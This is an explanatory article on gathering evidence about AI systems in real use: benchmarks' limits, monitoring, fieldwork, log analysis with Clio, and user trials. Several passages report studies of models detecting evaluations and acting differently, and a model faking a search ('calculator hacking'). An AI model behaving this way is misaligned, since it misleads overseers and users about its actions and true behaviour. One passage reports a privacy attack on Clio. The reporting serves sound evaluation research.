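# Evidence from AI in use: user research, pilots, audits and incident reports

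## What deployment evidence is and why model tests do not supply it

Deployment evidence is information about what an AI system does, and what effects it has, when people use it in a real setting. Researchers gather it by watching and interviewing users, running trials in working organisations, auditing systems already in service and collecting reports of harm. A model test, by contrast, scores a model's outputs on fixed inputs, with no real user or workplace involved. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as the default way of evaluating AI and argues that its biggest weakness is that it does not show how people interpret a system's output and act on it. Methods that study a system together with its users, tasks and surroundings are called contextual evaluation.

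### Model, system and setting

Suppose a hospital offers a chatbot to patients who have just gone home after surgery. The model is the trained network that turns their questions into replies, and an outside company probably built it for general use. The system is what the patients use. It combines the model with the hospital's written instructions to it, the leaflets and records it can search, a filter that blocks certain replies, and an app. The setting is everything around the system, including patients who are in pain or read English poorly, the nurses who take over difficult conversations, the rule that only a doctor may change a dose, and the night hours when no nurse is on duty.

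The same model can behave differently inside different products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two clinical tools that share one model. The simpler tool passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the software and instructions around it, and C the context of use. B can change when S or C changes, even if M stays fixed, so testing M alone cannot show how the two tools differ.

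An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that the effect of the surrounding software depends on the model, so a developer cannot measure it once and add it to any model's score. They tested three models under four sets of instructions. Coders who did not know which set was in use scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well the replies helped a user check them. Instructions that explicitly asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, an older model, stayed at 0.33 under all four sets, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. With only 60 transcripts per model, the figures are rough, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o is too wide for noise to explain.

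### From output to outcome

Several steps lie between a reply on a screen and a patient's recovery. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), the work of 30 experts on AI tools for low- and middle-income countries, divides evaluation into four levels that follow these steps. In the hospital's case, the output is the reply to a question about a swollen wound. Product behaviour is whether patients open the app, finish a conversation and come back. User behaviour is what they do next, such as taking the antibiotics or going to the emergency department. The final outcome is whether the infection clears.

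A good result at one step can be followed by a bad one at the next. The chatbot may give faultless replies that few patients read. Patients may read them every day and change nothing, like the unhealthy eater in an example from the Center for Global Development, who talks to a chatbot daily and keeps the same diet. An experiment on medical advice found a similar gap between the models' knowledge and their users' decisions. Patients may even follow the chatbot's advice exactly and fare worse, if an over-cautious system sends so many of them to the emergency department that those with serious infections wait longer. A poor score at the first step also need not mean harm at the last, because a nurse who reads each reply before it goes out will catch some of the bad ones.

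Practitioners find the steps hard to separate. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations that build AI tools for health, justice and social protection, and found that one signal often relates to several steps. When users drop out of a conversation, the cause may be a clumsy interface, a weak model, unclear content or a mistaken idea of what the tool is for. Final outcomes also take too long to observe, so teams use easier measures as proxies. Intelehealth, a telemedicine non-profit, treats how much doctors edit or override its AI's suggestions as a practical sign of quality and safety. This proxy is sensible, but its obvious weakness is that overrides will fall both if the suggestions improve and if tired doctors stop checking them.

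Schwartz and colleagues make a coarser distinction between first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, and second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of its use. In their scheme, benchmarks measure only first-order effects, such as how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires studies of programmes in operation.

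### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is how far a study's result is true of the people and setting it studied. If a hospital gives a chatbot to patients on one ward and fewer of them are readmitted than patients from another ward, the chatbot may be the reason. But if the first ward also gained a nurse that month, the study could be wrong to attribute the difference to the chatbot, even among its own patients.

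External validity is how far the result holds for other people, settings and times. Even if a careful study shows that the chatbot cut readmissions, the finding might not hold at a rural clinic with older patients and no night staff, or at the same hospital after the supplier replaces the model.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. Suppose the hospital counts a conversation as "resolved" when the patient stops typing. Patients who give up also stop typing, so the count would rise if the chatbot frustrated more patients into giving up.

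Benchmarks also have problems with construct validity, which is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In one of the paper's examples, mathematics problems taken from an exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them does not predict success with larger numbers. The review covers papers up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better.

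### What model tests leave out

In the same study as their experiment on instructions, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks to see how much they reveal about alignment in deployment. Alignment here means roughly how well a system's conduct fits what people want from it. Two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of interaction, using its paper and documentation to judge what it was meant to score. All 16 got 0 for verification support, which means helping users check a reply, for instance by giving citations or clearly signalling doubt. Fifteen got 0 for process steerability, the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. The exception was τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under set policies and scored 1.

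These are large omissions for the hospital, because a patient at home at midnight has few other ways to tell a sound answer from a guess. Using real data does not fix the problem by itself. WildBench draws on more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots, yet it scores single replies against a checklist. Vishwarupe and colleagues took their eight features mostly from research on human-computer interaction, and they acknowledge that a list from another field would expose different gaps. Their coding was also strict, so a zero can hide partial coverage.

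Even a benchmark that scored all eight features would keep users, inputs and software fixed, whereas all three change in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, counting 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the median kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, although the reverse was true for the kinds that varied most. Changes in users cannot explain all of the variation, because OpenAI was also revising the models' standing instructions during these periods, but a test of the model alone would miss both causes.

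To forecast misbehaviour before a release, the researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in the live product was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the replay software and the live product; changes in what users asked mattered less.

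### Models that can recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that can do so may behave differently in the two. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and genuine conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and in each of three commercial families, the newest model did best. Williams and colleagues put the question to GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named something like "solution".

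In both studies, researchers asked the model directly whether it was being tested. This shows what the model can detect, but not whether it would raise the possibility unprompted, so developers also look for unprompted remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model states that it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in live traffic. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

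A model's ability to detect tests is less closely linked to its behaviour than one might expect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found that 24 detected tests better than chance. They then gave 35 models a set of harmful requests under several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the reply, the kind of distortion evaluators fear because it makes models look safer. Yet it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt insisted that the situation was real. Of 15 correlations between the study's different measures of test awareness, only one was statistically significant. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial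 ones may behave differently. For now, it is safest to treat a good score on exam-style questions as evidence only of how a model answers such questions.

### Monitoring after release

If tests before release cannot settle how a system will behave, someone has to keep measuring afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up this work in its report AI 800-4 of March 2026. There, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement, whether continuous or not. They sort it into six categories:

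- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- Security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The hospital would find it easiest to monitor whether its chatbot was running. Whether patients understood the replies is a human-factors question, and this kind of monitoring seems limited in practice. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. Human factors made up a larger share of the attendees' comments than of the papers' content, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of neglect. One attendee wanted to know who was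 using a system, since the stakes are very different for children and doctors. This method collects informed opinion about where monitoring falls short, but it cannot show how often monitoring fails.

The NIST definition is also narrower than deployment evidence. It covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but excludes wider economic and social trends. A hospital could monitor a system carefully under this definition and still need a separate study to learn whether its patients recovered sooner.

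### The case for model tests

A model test costs little, and the hospital can repeat it after every change to the chatbot. It can put the same questions to three suppliers and compare the answers, which a study of three different hospitals would not allow. Above all, it can run the test before any patient sees a wrong reply. The Center for Global Development sets a modest minimum of 30 to 50 representative interactions, expert review of the replies, and pass marks agreed in advance, including at least one for safety.

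Tests are also useful for finding rare dangers. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, but evaluators can search for it with deliberately hostile tests. When a model can edit files or send messages, testing it on live systems risks causing the damage the evaluation is meant to prevent.

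NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model tests are useful and often necessary, but criticize the field for valuing comparability over validity.

Data from use can improve the tests themselves. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time by replaying conversations, compared with 54% using a set of intentionally difficult prompts. However, for GPT-5.4 their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Replay also stops at the model's reply, before any user has acted on it.

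Seven other kinds of evidence cover the steps that model tests miss. Each has its own gaps, so people have developed various frameworks for combining them.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers best | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | How do models compare on the same inputs? | Users, setting and everything after the output |
| Observation, interviews and logs | How do people really use the system, and where do they work around it? | Whether the system caused what researchers saw |
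| People and AI on set tasks | Do people perform better with the system than without it? | Real stakes, habits and interruptions |
| Preference tests and user ratings | Which output or system do people like better? | Whether the answer they like is right or good for them |
| Pilot in one organisation | Can this service make the system work, and should it go further? | What would have happened without the system |
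| Randomised trial in a working setting | Did the system change outcomes here? | Other places and later versions |
| Audit | Does the system meet a stated standard? | Harms that the standard leaves out |
| Incident reports | What kinds of harm can occur? | How often they occur, because total use is seldom known |

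## Observing, interviewing and logging people at work with an AI system

The most direct way to learn what people do with an AI system is to go where they use it and watch. Researchers also interview users, study logs (the records that software keeps of its own use) and ask users to keep diaries. The methods work best together. A nurse may not mention a shortcut in an interview because it has become a habit, and a log can show that the nurse clicked a button but not why.

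### Fieldwork, interviews and diaries

Suppose the hospital with the post-surgery chatbot now has nurses read each draft reply before it goes to the patient, and wants to know how they review the drafts. A researcher gets permission from the hospital and the nurses, then chooses shifts that are likely to differ, such as a weekday morning and a night with one nurse on duty. On each shift, the researcher sits close enough to see the screen and records events in order, with times. Good observers separate what they saw from what they think it means. "Accepted the draft after four seconds while the phone rang" is an observation, while "trusts the chatbot" is a guess to check later. They write up their notes the same day, while they still remember what their abbreviations mean.

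Contextual inquiry, a method from software design, adds questions to observation. The user does their real work while the researcher, acting like an apprentice, asks about each puzzling step soon after it happens. The researcher also offers interpretations for the user to correct. For example, a researcher who sees a nurse copy a draft into a separate window might suggest that the nurse wants a record of it. The nurse might explain that the app logs staff out after five minutes and deletes their edits. Silent observation would not have revealed this reason. But questions slow the work down, and a nurse who has to explain each step may take more care over it.

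Interviews cover events that no observer saw. Most interviewers use a semi-structured guide, which fixes the topics but lets them follow up. They learn more by asking about particular occasions than by asking for opinions. People asked "Do you check the drafts?" may give the answer that hospital policy requires, but "Tell me about the last draft you rejected" prompts them to describe what happened in detail. Even honest people remember routine work badly, and software developers have misjudged whether an AI tool made them faster or slower.

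In a diary study, participants write short entries over days or weeks, at set times or whenever a particular event occurs. The hospital could ask patients to send a sentence and a screenshot each time they give up on the chatbot, then interview them about the entries. This method suits patients who use the chatbot at home late at night, when an observer would be unwelcome. But participants tire of writing, and patients in severe pain, whose experience matters a great deal, may be the least likely to make an entry.

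### From notes to findings

A few weeks of fieldwork can produce hundreds of pages of notes. Researchers code these notes, which here means attaching short labels to passages, such as "accepts draft during phone call". They group similar labels into categories, then return to the earlier notes with the revised labels. They also look for cases that do not fit, since these show where a category is too broad. A second person often codes some of the notes independently, and disagreements between the two show which labels are vaguely defined.

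In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses got around hospital barcode scanners. They gathered every apparent workaround from their notes and records, agreed on a definition of each, and checked hospital policies to confirm that it broke the rules. Then they reviewed the evidence again, expanding some categories and dropping others. Their final list includes only workarounds that someone had seen, reported or documented.

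A single clear case is enough to show that a problem exists, such as one nurse losing edits when the app logs out. To learn how common the problem is, the hospital needs to study a much larger, representative sample of nurses.

A small study is likely to find common problems but may miss rare ones. If a fraction p of nurses have a problem and a researcher studies n nurses chosen at random, the chance of seeing the problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 12 nurses, that chance is 97% for a problem that affects a quarter of the staff, but only 46% for one that affects 5%. A small study is also poor at distinguishing common problems from rare ones. If 3 of the 12 nurses have a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all nurses who have it runs from about 5% to 57%.

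Even that range is too optimistic for most fieldwork. The formula assumes that every affected nurse shows the problem during the visit. It also assumes a random sample, but participants tend to be volunteers on wards whose managers agreed to let a researcher in.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes unless doctors catch it early. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system that looks for the disease in photographs of the eye. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

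Before the AI system arrived, nurses took the photographs and specialists elsewhere read them. Beede and colleagues learned that nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and that specialists took another week or two to reply. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message, hoping for a faster answer. The AI system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, and it had identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy.

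*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes regular visits to 11 clinics over eight months, during which researchers watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. Another study measured the AI system's performance at the same time.

The fieldwork found problems that an accuracy figure does not measure. The system's designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality to avoid mistakes. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told these patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily miss work or had no car. Nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

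Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The researchers responded to what they saw by changing the protocol during the study, so that eye specialists would review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. A conventional accuracy study would probably have left the original rule in place until the end. Beede also reports that nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Some nurses had hoped to use the system's results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

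None of this contradicts the system's good test results, because an accurate system can still cost some patients a day's pay. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme and found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease.

The rejection rate is specific to these clinics and this version of the system, and better lamps or a more tolerant model would change it. But wherever a system requires cleaner inputs than busy staff can supply, somebody has to deal with the rejected cases. The fieldwork cannot show how many people skipped their referral or lost their sight as a result.

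### Barcode scanners and their workarounds

Hospitals introduced barcode scanners to prevent medication errors at the bedside. A nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software warns the nurse if they do not match the prescription. The scanners are not AI, but nurses using them are in much the same position as people who check an AI's output, because both have to make time for a safety step in a busy job. Koppel and colleagues studied the scanners from 2003 to 2006 at a 470-bed hospital in the American Midwest and four East Coast hospitals with 929 beds between them.

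They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient. In another, they did steps out of order, recording a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs and their own belt rings and scanned those instead. Some muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

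Few of these actions came from simple carelessness. Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, and computer carts too large to fit into patients' rooms. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because the pharmacy had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. The researchers linked 19 of the 31 causes to a single workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, so a hospital that only retrained its nurses would leave most of the causes in place.

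The researchers compiled this list using several methods. They carried out 62 structured observations, recording set features of each drug round, and shadowed 31 nurses. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists and managers, and attended staff meetings about the scanners. At the Midwest hospital, a team also went through each step of giving a drug, asked how it could fail, and listed 202 possible failures, 92 of them involving the scanners.

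The fifth source was a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals. Nurses went ahead without a confirming scan for 10.3% of 307,698 drug administrations and for 4.2% of patient identifications, and the software asked for a reason each time. The researchers used these reasons to decide what to watch and ask about next, and their observations helped them interpret the log.

The logs alone would have missed most types of workaround, since Koppel and colleagues list them as a source for only 3 of the 15. For example, when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband on a doorjamb, the log shows a successful scan. The reasons recorded for overrides were also often too vague to be useful. Of the 31,772 drug overrides that the researchers could classify, 24,620 were for scanning failures in which the nurse had not specified whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

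The study lists errors that each workaround could cause, but it was not designed to measure harm and does not show how often those errors happened. Some workarounds may have helped patients who needed a drug urgently. The scanners also did some good, as 23,828 warnings over a later year at the East Coast hospitals apparently led staff to change the drug or patient instead of overriding the alert. Workarounds have persisted, though. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI included them among its top ten concerns in 2024.

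### Behaviour under observation

People may behave differently when they know that someone is watching. The nurses in the barcode study knew they were being observed, and Koppel and colleagues argue that this should have made them follow the rules more closely. If so, nurses use workarounds more often than the researchers observed.

This is a good answer for a study of rule-breaking, but not for one that finds people being diligent. Nurses who read every chatbot draft with care may be doing so because a researcher is watching. Observed shortcuts are therefore stronger evidence than observed diligence. The answer also fails when a shortcut has become so normal that staff think of it as good practice. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed such cases.

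Researchers can reduce the effect by staying until people get used to them, or by describing the study in general terms, as Koppel and colleagues did when they told nurses that they were studying medication administration. Some researchers go further and conceal from staff what the observer is really looking for, which means that staff cannot fully consent to the study. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on this kind of disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals.

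Researchers can use logs to estimate how much being observed changes people's behavior, without deceiving anyone. If the hospital's nurses spend 20 seconds on each draft while the researcher is present and five seconds in the weeks before and after, the difference is a rough measure of the effect.

### Users as judges of their own tasks

In all these studies, a researcher decides what the evidence means. The Harvard computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Glassman would give users more of that work. In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, they argue that for open-ended tools such as chatbots, the gold standard should be people judging the output on their own tasks, as they do them. They rank this above both benchmarks and laboratory studies with assigned tasks.

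Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that tests before release can reveal a bad system but cannot give much confidence that a system is good. They give two reasons. First, a developer who wants to use a digit-reading system in a new country can test it on handwriting collected there, but nobody can collect a comparable sample of every document that people might ask a language model to summarise. Second, the correct output often depends on the user. A doctor looking for chronic conditions and a doctor worried about a new drug need different summaries of the same patient's records, so no single answer key would serve both.

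Doshi-Velez and Glassman ask designers to do more than tell users to be careful. Designers would have to make checking quick and limit the harm from mistakes, as email programs do when they flag a suspicious message but leave the decision to the reader. Omissions are the hardest errors to check. A doctor can skip an irrelevant line in a summary, but cannot notice a missing drug interaction without going back to the full record. They suggest that the tool could also summarise what it left out, or sort the omitted material into groups for the user to scan, though they recognise that these aids could also present wrong information confidently.

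Microsoft's work on PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is around them, shows how much users' own tasks can change the assessment of a system. According to Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance*, the glasses' face-recognition algorithm had scored above 90% in earlier tests, but the whole system recognised only 10% of people in realistic data, where they were not always facing the camera. Some of the misses mattered little to wearers, though an overall accuracy score would count them as errors. If the glasses were pointing at someone's chest, the feedback prompted the wearer to look up, and the system then found the face. But wearers were puzzled when they heard the name of someone who had already left.

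Doshi-Velez and Glassman's proposal is less convincing where users lack the knowledge to judge, as the hospital's patients often do, or the time to check, as the nurses with barcode scanners often did. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how well people would do this work, even with good tools. Doshi-Velez and Glassman also accept that testing in advance could be enough for a narrow, repetitive use, such as summarising notes in one hospital department. Their case is strongest for general-purpose assistants, whose developers cannot foresee what each user will need.

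### What a log records

Observers can follow only a few people at a time, whereas a log covers everyone who uses the software. At its simplest it is a list of events with times. Evaluators look especially for four kinds of event:

- Override: the user rejects or replaces the system's output.
- Edit: the user keeps the output but changes it.
- Retry: the user repeats or rewords a request.
- Abandoned session: the user leaves before finishing the task.

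Many logs also contain thumbs-up ratings, though only from the users who choose to give them.

All four events are ambiguous. For example, a doctor may edit a draft to correct a dangerous mistake or to change its style. Researchers can learn more by comparing the draft with the final text. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares words that express uncertainty in AI-drafted medical notes and in the final versions. But such a comparison cannot reveal errors that the doctor missed.

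A Stanford group that studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, found that friction between user and model was common and often productive, because it pushed people to make their requests clearer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises the findings. A retry is therefore only sometimes a failure, and a company that tried to minimise retries could end up with users who settle for the first answer.

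### Reading a 90% acceptance rate

Suppose the hospital's nurses can accept, edit or reject each draft reply, and the log shows that they accept 90%. The nurses may accept so many because the drafts are good, because they aren't checking them, or because they just want to clear the screen.

The hospital can begin by having experienced nurses review a random sample of drafts without knowing which ones their colleagues accepted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. If the ward nurses check carefully, they might accept all 900 sound drafts and reject the 100 faulty ones. If they reject one draft in ten for reasons unrelated to its quality, they will accept about 810 sound drafts and 90 faulty ones. The log shows 900 acceptances either way, but in the second case up to 90 patients get bad advice. The hospital can tell careful checking from none by the acceptance rate for faulty drafts, which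 is 0% in the first case and 90% in the second.

The review cannot show whether a nurse who accepted a faulty draft trusted it without checking or only clicked to move on. Someone has to follow what happens after the click. A nurse who relies on the draft sends it and turns to the next patient, while one who only wants to clear the screen may accept it, then phone the patient and say something different. An observer would see the difference in a single shift. The hospital could also compare accepted drafts with the messages and calls patients received.

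| Explanation | Acceptance of faulty drafts | What the nurse does | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, checked | Low | Reads the draft and looks up the record | The draft |
| Unchecked advice | About the same as for sound drafts | Accepts within seconds and moves on | The draft, including any mistakes |
| A click to move on | About the same as for sound drafts | Accepts, then phones or writes separately | The nurse's own advice |

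The time a draft stays on screen, which the log already records, is an unreliable measure of how carefully a nurse checked it. An expert may need only a few seconds for a routine reply, and a distracted nurse may leave a draft open for ten minutes without reading it. If faulty drafts are rare, the review also needs to be large. When only 1% are faulty, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, too few to estimate how often nurses catch them. In that case, reviewers can look at more drafts on risky subjects such as infections and doses. Checking may also vary by shift, with nurses reading drafts carefully in the morning and hardly checking them at night.

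### Medical scribes, coding agents and unapproved tools

Recent studies of language-model tools at work show that many people who have a tool use it only some of the time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a trial of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The trial involved 238 doctors at UCLA. Those with a scribe used it for about 30% to 34% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it.

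The review also covers a study of 332 doctors that shows how the choice of measure can make a product seem more heavily used than it is. Over eight weeks, the share of doctors using the scribe rose from 15% to 50%, but the share of notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%. If the doctors using it by the end wrote about as many notes as their colleagues, they used it for roughly three in ten of their notes.

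Researchers can use logs like these to count the visits without a scribe, but not to learn why doctors went without one. Doctors in the UCLA trial did not strongly agree that the drafts were as good as their own notes, and the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. Some doctors may therefore have saved the scribe for simple visits. Some patients may also have objected to being recorded. A researcher doing contextual inquiry could ask doctors for their reasons as they left the scribe off, and the answers could help a hospital decide whether to buy a better scribe or change how it asks for consent.

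Coding agents, which write and run software for users, leave much richer records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is using about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude Code to estimate how much time such agents save. It has Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI and compares this with the actual time. According to Anthropic, preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

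The weak point of this method is Claude's time estimates. METR compared these with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. But if every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimates would still greatly exaggerate the time saved. A constant error like this would distort the comparison between models less.

Logs are least helpful for studying tools that an employer has not approved. If a doctor pastes notes into a personal chatbot account because the hospital's AI scribe is clumsy, the hospital's log shows only that the doctor rarely uses the scribe. A manager could conclude that the doctor has little interest in AI. The chatbot's provider has a record of the conversation but may not be able to tell that the user was at work in a hospital. Interviewers have a better chance of finding out what the doctor is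 doing, provided they can promise that nobody will be punished for it.

### Summarising large chat logs with Clio

Providers of popular chatbots hold millions of conversations, far too many for people to read, and many of them are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built to summarise them, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Clio works in five steps:

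1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and sorts the answers into clusters. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
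4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. The software arranges the clusters into broader groups for an analyst to browse.

The analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each cluster, but not the conversations. To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

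Analysing many conversations together can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio grouped requests from many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Privacy protections are weaker in safety investigations like this one than in research on general use. Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

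In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, including METR and the Stanford researchers, use the tool to ask their own questions about Claude usage data. The pilot showed that the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a fault in every conversation will find one, however small, and can then describe agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld one whole set of results from an Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

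Mistakes like this are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

The 94% figure also comes only from sorting conversations by subject, and Anthropic advises against citing it for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which the Oxford group was interested in. Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including "nothing notable", and using the clusters only to see what each category contains.

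Tests of the privacy protections have had mixed results. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted. Anthropic considers this type of attack possible but impractical against its live service.

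### What logs leave out

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's analysis of chat logs cannot show what people did with an answer or establish for certain what they intended when they asked. Clio is also unsuited to studying rare events because it discards small clusters. A single case of a patient coming to serious harm after bad advice would not appear in the results.

Logs also leave out people who don't use the system, and a study may exclude some who do. The hospital's log doesn't cover patients who found the app too confusing to open or nurses who went back to the telephone. The pilot with outside researchers excluded Anthropic's business customers, so we may learn little from it about companies that have built Claude into their work.

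Interviewing people whose logs are also available would fill some of these gaps. A researcher could ask a patient what happened after a particular conversation, or a nurse why a particular draft took ten minutes. Anthropic now tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Combining the two could connect what groups of users say with what they do, but it would still leave out people who do not use Claude or do not agree to an interview.

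## Testing people and AI together on set tasks

Watching people at work shows how they use an AI system, but rarely whether they would have done better without it. A controlled user study can show this for a particular task. Researchers recruit users, randomly assign them to work with or without the system, give each a scenario with a known good answer, and score their final decisions.

### How the experiments work

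The hospital could run such a study on its post-surgery chatbot. Its surgeons would write a short case, such as a patient whose wound turns red and hot four days after an operation, and agree on the right response, perhaps phoning the ward that day. The hospital would then recruit people similar to its patients and randomly assign half to use the chatbot and half to use the printed leaflet it gave out before. Everyone would read the same case and choose from the same list of actions. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, education and medical knowledge, so a large difference between their decisions would probably come from the chatbot.

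The choice of control group matters because almost any chatbot would look useful compared with no help at all, and the hospital needs to know whether this one works better than the leaflet. The hospital could also give the case directly to the model. If the model answers well alone but people who use it answer badly, something is going wrong in their conversations with it.

Researchers often call these experiments human uplift studies, where uplift means the improvement in people's performance when they have the AI system. Methods are still developing. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, start from four kinds of validity: the three described earlier, plus whether the data are strong enough to support the claimed effect. They add a fifth principle that covers transparency and repeatability. Paskov, Wei and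 colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems they face and recorded some emerging solutions, including standard libraries of tasks. The US government has only a draft guide, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment on 24 November. (SI is short for super intelligence.)

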